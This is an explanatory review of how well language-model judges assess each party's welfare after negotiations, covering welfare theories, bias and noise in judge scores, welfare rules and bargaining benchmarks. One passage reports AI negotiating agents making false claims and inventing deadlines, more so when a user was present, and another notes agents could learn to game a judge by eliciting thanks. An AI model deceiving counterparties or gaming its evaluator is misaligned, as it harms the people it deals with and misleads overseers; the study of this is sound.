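# Can a language model judge fairly assess how well off each party ended up?

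## What it means to say how well off each party ended up

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade a conversation from a record of what everyone said and did. Researchers first used them to mark answers to questions, since a model is cheaper and faster than a human marker. Researchers now use them to judge how each party fared in negotiations, disputes, customer-service calls and group decisions, where several people or AI agents each have their own goals. Developers use these scores to compare AI negotiators and to train new agents, which learn whatever behaviour raises the score. If the scores are biased towards one side, the comparison or the trained agent will be too.

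A *judge* is a language model that reads a *transcript*, the written record of what the parties said and did, and scores or compares the parties. A *party* is any person or AI agent whose interests the outcome affects, including one who never speaks, such as a child in a custody dispute. *Welfare* is how well off a party is after the interaction, but this is too vague to assess without a more specific definition. Few studies directly test whether judges assess welfare correctly. Many test something close to it, such as whether an agent reached its goal or whether a customer seemed pleased.

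### What a judge reads and what it returns

A judge receives at least a transcript and an instruction. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) filled a template with a description of the task, the number of items and their value to one player, the dialogue, any extra information, and a question. They wrote every task from that player's viewpoint, so the model never received the partner's values.

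In other designs, the judge scores each party. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) simulated social encounters in which each character had a private goal, such as buying a chair for $80 or selling it for $90. GPT-4 then scored each character on seven dimensions, including goal completion (0 to 10) and financial and material benefits (−5 to 5), and gave a reason for each score. A recent successor, *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), gives its judge, GPT-5.2, far more information: a summary of what every agent knows, wants and may share; a table of who owns which fact; and a transcript that marks who could see each message. The judge returns structured decisions, and fixed formulas turn them into scores. Those scores measure privacy and the handling of information, so a high score does not establish that an agent ended up better off.

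Some judges don't assess each party separately. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), models either scored a whole conversation from 0 to 10 or picked the more successful of two conversations. Neither result can show whether one speaker ended up well off and the other badly off.

### Two campers

The following example adapts a game from *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 1,030 negotiations between people playing neighbours at a campsite. Campers A and B must divide three units of food, three of water and three of firewood. Each knows how much the items are worth to them but not to the other.

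| | Food | Water | Firewood | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value per unit | 5 | 4 | 3 | |
| B's value per unit | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| A receives | 3 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| B receives | 0 | 2 | 3 | 23 |

A's total is 3 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 19, and B's is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. Together they hold 42 points, the most any division could yield with these values, and B is four points ahead.

Suppose the transcript ends with A thanking B for being so generous, and B grumbling that A may as well have the food, since B's group will manage somehow. A reader who does not know the values would probably conclude that A did better. A sounds delighted, and B sounds like someone who has given in. A also got the food, which most people would guess matters more than firewood on a camping trip. A reader who assumed that both campers had A's values would value B's bundle at 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 17 and A's at 19, and would also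 conclude that A did better. Only the number of packages, five for B and four for A, would suggest that B did better.

The tone has other possible explanations. A may thank everybody warmly, and B may have complained from the start to get more water. A judge that has both sets of values no longer needs to guess what the tone means, although it still has to work out the final deal and add up the values. The first thing to establish about any study of this kind is therefore what the judge could see.

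### Three standards of truth

We can call a judge mistaken only if we have a standard to check its assessment against. Researchers use three standards, and the same assessment can be right by one and wrong by another.

A *payoff* is a party's outcome in points or money. It is computed from values that the researchers fix in advance, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Here, A's payoff is 19 points and B's is 23. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) separates binding offers from the surrounding chat, so that a program can calculate each side's gain without interpreting the dialogue. The weakness of payoffs is that the values come from the experimenter, and real disputes seldom have a table of points. Chawla and colleagues assigned each participant's priorities at random and paid a bonus of 8.33 cents a point. At that rate, B would have earned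 about $1.92 and A about $1.58, a small but real difference.

A *self-report* is a party's own rating of the outcome or the experience. Chawla and colleagues also asked participants to rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale. Satisfaction was only loosely related to points, with a correlation of 0.376, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Some participants did poorly but were satisfied because they thought their partner had good reasons for claiming the items. So A might sincerely report a 5 and B a 3. A judge that then placed A above B would match the self-reports but get the payoffs wrong. Self-reports are also limited because A doesn't know what B's bundle was worth to B, or what A could have gotten by bargaining harder.

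An *outside rater* is an uninvolved person who rates the parties from the transcript. Such ratings are often the only standard available, because nobody fixed any values beforehand and nobody can now ask the parties. They are also the weakest of the three standards as evidence about welfare. Raters generally lack the same facts that the judge lacks, and A's thanks could mislead them just as easily, so close agreement between judge and raters may reflect a shared mistake.

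Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts scored satisfaction in 50 simulated mediations. Their agreement was 0.344 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models' agreement with the experts' majority view ranged from 0.229 to 0.358. When experts agree this little, it is hard to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. The comparison is also unreliable if the model and the human raters work from different material. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), the judge, Claude Opus 5, read the text that AI speakers had produced, while five human experts listened to the audio with automatic subtitles. In a few conversations the speech had diverged from the text, so the judge and the experts rated different content.

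With recent models, high satisfaction scores still often accompany failed tasks. *GAUGE* (2026) compared satisfaction scores produced by models with a mechanical check of whether an AI agent had completed a simulated customer's retail task. Between 44% and 70% of the conversations that scored at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction failed the check, depending on which model played the customer and how the satisfaction score was produced. No real customers gave ratings, so the result depends on both how well models predict satisfaction and how well satisfaction indicates success.

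### Accounts of welfare

Philosophers have long argued over what these standards should measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes well-being as what is good *for* a person and sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists name goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that benefit a person for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted.

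Payoffs fit most naturally with the second family, since the points represent preferences. Self-reports come closest to felt experience, though "how satisfied are you with the outcome?" asks for a judgment as much as a feeling. Outside raters often work from something like a list, which might include enough food, a fair share and an intact relationship. These matches are rough, since a rater could equally be trying to guess what the party felt.

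Each family of theories faces a standard objection that has a counterpart in negotiation. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that supplies any experience one likes. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Similarly, a party deceived by a charming opponent may leave a negotiation happy but much poorer. The problem for desire theories is that some desires rest on mistakes. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Ahmed, who prefers to leave home at 6 only because he wrongly believes that leaving at 6.30 would make him miss his train. The usual solution is to count the preferences he would have if he were rational and fully informed, but no transcript records those. Objective-list theories are criticised as élitist because they can count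 a person as badly off for lacking things that the person neither wants nor enjoys.

The disagreement has practical consequences. *Concordance Between Life Satisfaction and Six Elements of Well-Being*, a survey of employees at a Minnesota health company, found that two thirds of those who rated their life satisfaction at 9 or 10 out of 10 failed to meet five of the six elements on the researchers' list. Either these people had adapted to poor circumstances or the list left out what made them content, and the survey does not show which. Other people's impressions are also a limited guide, even when they know the person intimately. In one of the studies in *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, most correlations between people's ratings of their own loneliness and their partners' ratings of them on the same questionnaire were between 0.42 and 0.55. A judge with a dozen lines of bargaining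 has much less information than a partner.

### Comparing one person with another

Even with a settled theory of welfare, we would still have to judge whether A ended up better off than B. Many economists have denied that anyone can do this. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes Lionel Robbins's 1932 statement of this view: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."

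If we halve all of B's values in the campsite example, to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, B still ranks every possible deal as before and would make the same choices. But B's bundle is now worth 11.5 points, and A, with 19, appears to be better off. Nothing in B's behaviour favours one scale over the other. In general, if *u* is a numerical record of someone's preferences, then so is *a* + *bu* for any number *a* and any positive *b*, and each person can have a different *a* and *b*. Such rescaling can reverse comparisons of levels ("B is better off than A") and comparisons of units ("B gained more than A lost"). A judge makes the first kind of comparison when it says who came out ahead, and anyone who adds the parties' welfare together relies on the second.

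This result is especially awkward for preference theories. Economists took up preferences partly because pleasure is hard to measure and to weigh between people, but preferences alone give one ranking per person and no way to link the rankings. Greaves and Lederman examine a well-known attempt to link them using preferences about being one person, with that person's tastes, rather than another. They conclude that it either overrides what people want for their own lives, leaves many comparisons unsettled, or requires other commitments that are hard to accept. They do not conclude that comparison is hopeless. It seems plain that a donor who gives up $5 loses less than a child gains from the mosquito net it pays for. To support such comparisons, hedonists can appeal to similar brain states, and objective list theorists to people's circumstances. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism,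 and Interpersonal Comparability*, rejects the economists' orthodoxy altogether and argues for measuring happiness in numbers that can be compared across people.

List takes a middle position that suits the study of judges. He argues that evidence about behaviour does not determine how two people compare, but that a convention can, for instance by tying utility to something observable. One such convention sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. Each camper could win at most 36 points, so A scores 19/36, or 0.53, and B scores 23/36, or 0.64. Another convention compares their cash bonuses, which is easy, though money may not be what matters morally. A judge's scores of 7 for A and 5 for B mean that A is better off only under some such convention, which the scoring instructions have to supply.

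### Who was right, who behaved well, who won

A judge may also assess who was right or who behaved well instead of how well off each party ended up. A tenant with an entirely justified complaint can still lose the flat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving to charity may be morally good without settling whether it is good for the giver. Zhou and colleagues made this distinction by scoring obedience to social rules separately from goals and finances.

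Evidence from current models suggests that a party's conduct is a poor guide to its payoff. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games, including the campsite game, and computed payoffs from each side's private values. A separate judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for misconduct such as false claims and invented deadlines. When a simulated user took part in the negotiation, that user's side earned 13.7% more on average, and misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. But misconduct and payoff were uncorrelated, so a judge would have had no basis in these games for rating a party as better off because it was courteous or because it bluffed.

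Who *won* is closer to welfare and easier to confuse with it. Suppose the campers trade badly, so that A takes all the firewood and one water, for 13 points, and B takes all the food and two water, for 17. B still wins by four points, but each of them is six points worse off than before. Some evaluations measure only who won. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a judge read pairs of negotiations and chose the one more favourable to the buyer. This comparison helps in choosing a buyer's agent but doesn't measure the seller's welfare.

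### Measuring a judge's errors

*Accuracy* is the share of a judge's answers that match the chosen standard or, for numerical scores, how close the scores are to it. A judge that correctly names the better-off camper in 80 of 100 negotiations is 80% accurate by the payoff standard.

*Differential error* is error that differs in size or direction between parties. Suppose A ended up with 19 points and B with 23. A judge that scored A at 22 and B at 18 would be three points too high for A and five too low for B, and would get their order wrong. If it scored both three points too high, the order would still be right. Differential error is therefore more serious than uniform error when someone uses the scores to compare parties, and it can also change which of several outcomes looks best.

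*Pearson correlation*, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It ignores any constant gap between them. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart monitor that always reads ten beats too high, so its readings correlate perfectly with the true ones but are never correct. Correlation can hide differential error in the same way. If a judge scores payoffs perfectly except that it deducts five points from anyone who grumbles, its correlation with the truth is 1 within both groups, grumblers and everyone else. That judge would still have placed B below A at the campsite.

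*Cohen's kappa* measures how often two raters choose the same category, corrected for chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*), where *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that in 88% of cases two raters agree on whether the buyer or the seller did better. If each names the buyer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. If each names the buyer nine times in ten, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.33. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappas should be compared between studies only in broad terms.

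## How errors about one party affect totals and choices

A mediator may want to know which of two deals is better overall, and a developer may want a single number to train an agent on. Both have to combine the parties' scores, so an error about one party carries over into the total. The harm depends on the kind of error and the formula that combines the scores.

### Bias and noise

Let *w*ᵢ be the true welfare of party *i*, by whichever standard we have chosen. We can write the judge's estimate as

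*ŵ*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is a bias, a fixed amount by which the judge scores that party too high or too low, and *e*ᵢ is noise, which changes from run to run and averages zero. Differential error includes any difference between the parties' biases. If *b* is 5 for camper A and −3 for camper B, the judge shifts the comparison 8 points in A's favour every time.

If a developer runs the judge 100 times and averages the scores, the typical noise falls to a tenth of its size, but the bias stays the same. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that when models rank answers, more computation kept reducing the variance of their errors but left some bias. Using several judges helps if some are lenient where others are strict. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates judges through the items so that these differences cancel, but a bias that every judge shares would remain.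 Such a shared bias is plausible. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than with human raters (0.275 and 0.340), and both scored higher than the humans on average, by 23.04 and 9.54 points. These studies did not score welfare, but averaging works the same way whatever the scores measure.

Estimating a judge's bias requires an independent standard. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using models that grade their own answers. In one of its illustrations, the judge's score is 0.8 times the answer's true quality, plus 0.25 if the judge wrote it. If the judge's answer and another model's both have a quality of 0.5, they score 0.65 and 0.40. But if the judge's answer had a quality of only about 0.19, both would score 0.40, and the judge would look fair. The researchers therefore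 used a regression to compare models' scores with human ratings of the same answers, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, favoured their own. The same regression would work for negotiations, with known payoffs as the standard and a separate term for each role, such as buyer or seller.

Overall agreement is less informative because it doesn't separate consistent differences in leniency from noise. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) simulated graders whose agreement was below zero on Krippendorff's alpha, where zero means chance-level agreement. Agreement rose substantially once they subtracted each grader's general leniency or strictness, so most of the disagreement had come from those consistent differences.

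### The same bias under three welfare rules

A *welfare rule* is a formula that turns the parties' separate scores into one number. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes several. The utilitarian rule adds the scores. A rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls uses only the lowest score, which belongs to the worst-off party. Nash welfare takes the geometric mean, which ranks deals in the same order as multiplying the scores together. The product rises with each party's score but, for a given total, is lower when the scores are more unequal.

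In Deal 1, the campsite deal from before, A takes all the food and one unit of water, and B takes the rest. Deal 2 moves one more unit of water from B to A, which swaps their payoffs. The table shows the true payoffs for both deals, then the scores from a judge that adds 5 points to A's payoff and subtracts 3 from B's.

| | A | B | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1, true | 19 | 23 | 42 | 19 | 437 |
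| Deal 2, true | 23 | 19 | 42 | 19 | 437 |
| Deal 1, judged | 24 | 20 | 44 | 20 | 480 |
| Deal 2, judged | 28 | 16 | 44 | 16 | 448 |

With the true scores, the deals tie under all three rules. With the judge's scores, they still tie on the sum, but Deal 1 scores higher on the minimum and the product. A mediator who used either of those two rules would choose Deal 1, which gives A four points fewer than Deal 2. A loses out because the judge overrated A, and these two rules favour the party who seems to have less.

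The same judge can also cause a worse mistake than breaking a tie badly. Suppose the alternative to Deal 2 is to give B all the water, for true payoffs of 15 and 27. The judge reports 20 and 24, so the mediator would choose this deal over Deal 2 by either the minimum (20 against 16) or the product (480 against 448). The worse-off camper would then get 15 points instead of 19. When biases are fixed, choosing by the minimum can never lower the worst-off party's payoff by more than the gap between the highest and lowest bias, which is 8 points here. If the judge overrated both campers equally, the minimum would still pick the right deal. Choosing by the product can lower the worst-off party's payoff by more than that gap. For example, the product would rank a deal truly worth 4 and 32 points (judged 9 and 29) above one worth 17 and 13 (judged 22 and 10), which leaves the worse-off camper with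 9 fewer points.

The biases don't change how the sum ranks the deals, because they add the same amount, 5 − 3 = 2, to every total. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry explains that adding a different constant to each person's welfare leaves the sum's ranking unchanged, because the sum relies only on comparisons of gains and losses. The minimum relies on comparisons of levels, so its ranking can change. The sum's ranking can also change if the deals involve different people, because the biases may then add different amounts to different totals.

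If the judge overstates A's welfare by 20% and understates B's by 20%, both products shrink by the same factor, 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and remain tied. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) calls this property scale invariance. But the sums are now 41.2 for Deal 1 and 42.8 for Deal 2, so a mediator who used the sum would choose Deal 2, which is better for A. A mediator who used the minimum would still choose Deal 1, which is better for B, by 18.4 to 15.2. We therefore can't tell whether A will gain or lose just from knowing that a judge overrates A.

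Noise can also distort a rule's result, even if the judge has no bias. Suppose both campers truly have 21 points, and the judge scores each of them either 3 too high or 3 too low, independently and with equal probability. The sum is right on average. But the lower score is 18 in three runs out of four, and 24 only when both errors are upward, so the minimum averages 19.5. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that many welfare measures are biased when calculated from samples, although the bias vanishes as the sample grows. The remedy is to average each party's scores over many runs before taking the minimum.

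Cousins also warns that estimates of Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the parties' payoffs, are unstable. If A takes everything at the campsite, the payoffs are 36 and 0, and their geometric mean is 0. If a judge scores B at 1 instead of 0, the geometric mean rises to 6.

### When the bias depends on what was said

The sum is reliable for comparing deals only if the judge's bias in scoring each party stays the same from one deal to the next. A judge that reads transcripts may be influenced by their wording, which varies between deals.

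Suppose the judge adds 5 points to the payoff of anyone who says thank you. The campers agree on Deal 1 without comment, and the judge correctly reports a total of 42. In another negotiation they reach a more wasteful deal, in which A takes the food and one unit of firewood and B takes everything else. The true payoffs are 18 and 22, a total of 40, but both campers say thank you, so the judge reports 23 and 27, a total of 50. The difference between two reported totals is the true difference plus the change in the judge's combined bias toward the two campers. Here the wasteful deal is truly 2 points worse, but the thanks add 10, so the judge scores it 8 points higher than Deal 1.

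A complaint can hurt the party who makes it in the same way. If B complains about Deal 1 and nobody comments on Deal 2, the reported sums are 39 for Deal 1 and 42 for Deal 2. A mediator who used the sum would pick Deal 2, which is worse for B. An agent trained on such totals could also learn to elicit thanks instead of finding better deals.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) used GPT-4o to predict how far people would agree with statements, and found that models tended to rate short, generic statements higher. To counter this bias, they had GPT-4o also score how many of the person's specific points each statement covered, and lowered the ratings of vague statements. This reduces the bias they noticed, but other features of the wording could still affect the scores.

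### What a high correlation can hide

There are 64 ways to divide the campsite items. Suppose the judge that adds 5 to A and takes 3 from B scores both campers in every one, with no noise. As with the earlier judge that marked down grumblers, the correlation with the true payoffs is 1 within each group, here A's scores and B's scores. For all 128 scores together, it is

*r* = σ / √(σ² + *d*²/4) = 7.9 / √(62.5 + 16) = 0.89

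where σ is the standard deviation of the true payoffs, a measure of how widely they vary, and *d* is the 8-point gap between the biases. The correlation is high because payoffs vary much more from deal to deal than the bias varies between campers.

But this judge often gets the comparison wrong. It puts A ahead in 12 of the 32 divisions where B is truly ahead, so its accuracy there is 62.5%. It makes no mistakes in the other 32 divisions, where A is truly ahead.

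A correlation of 0.89 with experts would be high for a language model judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between judges and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. However, the experts were rating material such as counselling responses, not anyone's welfare.

Correlation also depends on the test cases. The same judge's correlation falls to 0.45 on Deals 1 and 2 alone, where the payoffs are only 19 or 23. Adding lopsided deals to a test would raise the correlation without improving the judge. The average signed error for each party, +5 for A and −3 for B, would reveal the judge's bias in both tests.

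### What a limit on every error can guarantee

So far we have assumed that we know the biases. Researchers in *generative social choice*, which combines language models with the mathematics of voting, have worked out what is possible when we know only a limit on how large the errors can be. In an earlier paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues collected people's opinions in their own words and produced a short list of statements to represent them. A language model writes candidate statements and predicts each person's utility for a statement, meaning how well it captures that person's view. They call this prediction a *discriminative query*. It resembles a judge's welfare score, although being well represented by a statement is only one way of being well off. They proved that their method was fair if the model answered perfectly, and tested the model's predictions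 on real participants.

Boehmer and colleagues then allowed for errors. They call discriminative queries *β-accurate* if the predicted utility for every person and statement is within β of the true utility. This definition covers both bias and noise.

We can apply the same idea to the campers. If the judge is never wrong by more than β, we can be certain that A is better off than B only if A's lowest possible welfare, *ŵ*_A − β, is above B's highest, *ŵ*_B + β. A's estimate must therefore exceed B's by more than 2β. The judge that adds 5 to A and takes 3 from B is never wrong by more than 5 points, so the gap has to be more than 10. Its scores for Deal 1 are 24 and 20, a gap of only 4, so we can't conclude that A is ahead, and B truly is. Its scores for Deal 2 are 28 and 16, a gap of 12, so we can be certain that A is ahead.

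The fairness guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. Suppose 100 people share five statements of equal length, so each statement represents 20 people. The guarantee rules out any case where at least 20 people would all value the same statement at or above a certain level, but each of them is matched to a statement they value below that level.

A weaker guarantee holds when the predictions are only β-accurate. At least one member of any such group gets a statement whose true value to them is at most 2β below the level in question. For example, on a six-point scale with β = 1, if 20 people would all give some statement a 6, at least one of them gets a statement that is truly worth 4 or more to them.

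If predicted utilities can be off by β, the method can lose β twice. It starts at the highest level of utility and works down, adding a statement whenever enough people are predicted to value it at the current level. Suppose β is 1. People who would truly give a statement a 6 may have a predicted score of only 5, so the method may not find enough support for it until it reaches level 5. Someone matched to a statement at that level may truly value it at only 4.

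Errors in writing the statements weaken the guarantee further. If people value the model's statements up to δ less than the method asked for, the possible shortfall grows to 2β + δ. The model may also find statements with only a fraction γ of the achievable support, or effectively search only up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. A group must then be 1/(γμ) times as large to be protected. If both fractions are 0.85, a group needs 28 members instead of 20.

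Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no method relying on such queries can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ. A stronger guarantee would need more accurate queries or further assumptions about the errors.

The guarantee requires the limit to hold for every prediction, so an average error of one point would not establish that β = 1. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's predictions are not guaranteed to stay within the limit. When they used two procedures to predict the same people's preferences with GPT-4o, the predictions were only weakly correlated. The guarantee also assumes that utility levels are comparable between people, because it applies one threshold to a whole group.

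β-accuracy also does not ensure that errors are spread evenly. A judge could predict the majority's utilities perfectly, overstate every minority member's by β, and still meet the definition. Only the minority would then risk getting statements that suit them less well than predicted.

Errors that favour nobody can still harm the worst-off people most. Boehmer and colleagues simulated groups of 60 people whose utilities they knew exactly, and added random errors to the predictions and the choice of statements. With β = 1, δ = 1 and both fractions at 0.85, average utility fell by 5%, from 4.49 to 4.26. Utility at the tenth percentile, the level that nine in ten people exceed, fell by 35%, from 1.51 to 0.98. The original, exact guarantee failed in 45 of 100 simulations, although the results were much better than the weakened guarantee requires.

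## Tests where each party's payoff is known

We chose the judge's biases in the campsite examples, but to measure a real judge's bias, researchers need interactions where they already know the right answer, such as bargaining games. Anyone who knows the deal and the players' values will calculate the same payoffs, so researchers can measure exactly how far off a judge's answer is. Even a failed negotiation has a definite payoff, which is zero in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper that trains an agent to play the campsite game.

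### From a dialogue to a payoff

To work out a payoff, a judge has to find the final agreement, assign the items to the right people, learn or infer each person's values, and do the arithmetic. A campsite dialogue that Kwon and colleagues used as a sample prompt shows how each step can go wrong. The prompt is written from the side of one camper, C, and gives C's values: 3 for food, 5 for water and 4 for firewood.

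C's partner, D, asks for all the food, then offers C two units of water and all the firewood. C wants some food too. D suggests keeping two food and one water while C gets "the reverse", and mentions that one unit of firewood would also be useful. C agrees to give it up and ends with one food, two water and two firewood, worth 3 + 10 + 8 = 21 points.

A judge could do the arithmetic correctly and still report the wrong payoff for C. It would report 22 points if it mistook D's earlier offer for the final deal, 25 if it missed the last concession, and 15 if it mixed up the campers and credited C with D's items. It can't calculate D's payoff the same way, because the prompt doesn't contain D's values.

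The first step, detecting whether the parties reached an agreement, can be hard. A missed agreement counts as no deal, which sets both parties' payoffs to zero. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) used a program instead of a judge to detect agreements by searching for the word "ACCEPT". In an early run with a small Llama model, the program found agreements in 70% of the free-form negotiations. Albayaydh and Zhao corrected the program, ran 30 new negotiations, and got 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements, so the true rate was about 97%. In one of the two, an agent had written out the "agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word. In the third failure, an agent had accepted its own proposal in the same message.

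### GPT-4's results in 2024

Kwon and colleagues built 35 tasks from four collections of negotiations between people. Players divided campsite supplies in one collection; books, hats and balls in another; and a painting, a lamp and an album in a third. In the fourth, they negotiated a job offer, including matters such as salary and days off. In some tasks, given at the end of the dialogue, the model had to state what one player had received or how many points that player had earned. In others, it had to judge how satisfied the players said they were.

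On four of the factual tasks at the end of the dialogue, GPT-4 averaged 65.3%. Every dialogue ended in an unambiguous deal, so Kwon and colleagues expected an expert human to score nearly 100%. The average combines two very different sets of results:

| Task | Always giving the most common answer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Items received, campsite | 35.6% | 91.6% |
| Items received, books, hats and balls | 45.4% | 94.9% |
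| Points earned, campsite | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Points earned, books, hats and balls | 25.7% | 66.4% |

GPT-4 read the deals well but added up the points badly. The reading scores slightly overstate how often it got a whole deal right, because they average over the separate items. If it got 91.6% of the campsite items right, it could have got the whole deal right in anywhere from 75% to 92% of dialogues. Its score for campsite points was lower than if it had given the same total every time.

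GPT-4 struggled with the arithmetic even without a dialogue to read. When Kwon and colleagues gave it only the items and their values and asked for the highest possible total, it was right about a third of the time in both games. The prompt required a single number with no other text, so GPT-4 could not write out its working. When the researchers let it reason step by step before answering, its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on the calculation tasks they tried. This also suggests that GPT-4 could read the deals well, since misreading a deal would usually have led to the wrong total.

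Giving a judge the parties' values may not be enough for it to use them correctly. GPT-4 always identified its own player's most and least important items when it saw only the campsite instructions. When the dialogue was added, it was right 90% of the time about the most important item and 75% about the least important, although the values were still in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues suggest that models attend more to recent text, so a long negotiation can make them overlook facts stated at the beginning.

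These tests measure payoff directly, but only for one player. Kwon and colleagues never asked a model to total both players' points, so the results can't show whether the model's errors favoured one player.

### A payoff calculator for both players

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) scored both players. They needed each player's payoff at the end of every dialogue to find good negotiating strategies. They used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, to work out the payoffs, and gave it several worked examples.

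In one of the games, players trade fruit, and a player's payoff is the value of their basket after the trade minus its value before. PaLM 2 first listed each player's fruit and values. It then wrote down who gave what to whom, added up the value of what each player received, and subtracted the value of what they gave away.

In an example that Gemp and colleagues count as a success, Elroy offers Alina a banana for two kiwis. Both value a banana at 5 and a kiwi at 1, so PaLM 2 reported a gain of 3 for Alina and a loss of 3 for Elroy. The arithmetic is right, but the dialogue ends before Alina answers. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that the players should ideally have confirmed the trade, and a stricter reader would have given both a payoff of zero because they didn't.

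In one example that PaLM 2 got wrong, John offers three kiwis for an apple, and Elroy asks for four. PaLM 2 correctly noted that they had not reached an agreement, but then invented a trade in which Elroy gave up six kiwis for four blueberries. Although it had all the values it needed, it valued the blueberries at 1 each, which was John's value, instead of Elroy's 3. It therefore reported that Elroy had lost 2 points. The correct answer was 0, and even the invented trade would have gained Elroy 6 points.

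Gemp and colleagues measured how often such errors occurred by generating 1,000 short dialogues for each of three endings: an accepted offer, a refusal, and a negotiation still in progress. In the fruit game, the larger version of PaLM 2 was wrong by an average of 6% of the range of possible payoffs. In a second game, in which players schedule a meeting and value each day differently, the average error was 7%.

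Those averages make the calculator look better than it was, because in two thirds of the dialogues the players made no deal, so the right answer was zero. When the players did make a deal, the average error was 14% in the fruit game and 11% in the scheduling game. The calculator also got the sign of the payoff wrong in 2% of the fruit deals and 16% of the agreed meetings. A smaller version of PaLM 2 was far worse at fruit deals, with an average error of 66%, but slightly better at agreed meetings, with 9%.

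The test dialogues were also easy. Each had two messages written from a template, with none of the reversals found in real haggling. Gemp and colleagues combined the errors for the player who made the offer with those for the player who answered it, so we can't tell whether the calculator favoured either role.

### What newer models can do

Recent studies mostly leave the calculation to a program, so they provide better evidence about reading than about arithmetic. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models playing customers and suppliers reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. A manual check found that software had interpreted all the final contracts correctly. This result is better than Albayaydh and Zhao's, but it concerns the contract terms, not a judge's opinion of who did well.

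In a campsite game run by Pan and colleagues in 2026, an agent reported that its user would get one firewood, one food and two water, and correctly valued them at 5 + 3 + 8 = 16 points. One example doesn't establish an accuracy rate, but GPT-4 could already do these sums when allowed to show its working, and current models are much better at mathematics. Arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a current judge that can reason before answering. These studies don't test whether such a judge reads a long, messy negotiation equally well for both parties.

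### A judge that considered only the buyer

The bargaining study *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* had a judge and the numbers needed to check its assessments. Buyers and sellers haggled over products such as cameras and bicycles. Each buyer had a maximum budget and each seller had a cost, so both sides' gains are easy to compute. In one camera negotiation, the buyer had a budget of $500 and the seller would accept anything above $400. They settled on $480, so the buyer gained $20 and the seller gained $80.

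The researchers computed a score for the buyer from three parts: the buyer's share of the available gain (20/100, or 0.2, in the camera example), how far the buyer had brought the price down from the seller's opening demand, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer originally wanted. They then coached AI buyers by describing this score in the buyers' instructions.

In a further test, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared pairs of negotiations between GPT-4o as the buyer and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the seller. It was given each pair in random order and had to choose the negotiation that seemed more favourable to the buyer, considering the outcome, the budget and the product's features. It chose the coached buyer over one that followed a fixed price schedule in about 85% of comparisons on average, and over one that simply reasoned before each move in roughly 70% to 83%.

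The researchers did not report whether the judge's choice in each pair matched the computed result. The averages agree, since the coached GPT-4o buyer also had the highest computed score, at 1.66 for single products against 1.13 and 1.09 for the other two methods. But this doesn't establish that the judge was accurate, because when it chose the uncoached buyer, it may have been wrong or that buyer may have got the better deal. Telling these apart would require comparing individual pairs.

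In the sample prompt, both negotiations end with a camera sold for $450. If the buyer had the same budget and bought the same camera in each, the buyer's profit was the same, yet the judge had to pick one of the two. It would have had to rely on something else, perhaps how the haggling went. The sample transcripts also include the seller's private thoughts, among them the lowest price the seller would take, which few real transcripts would contain.

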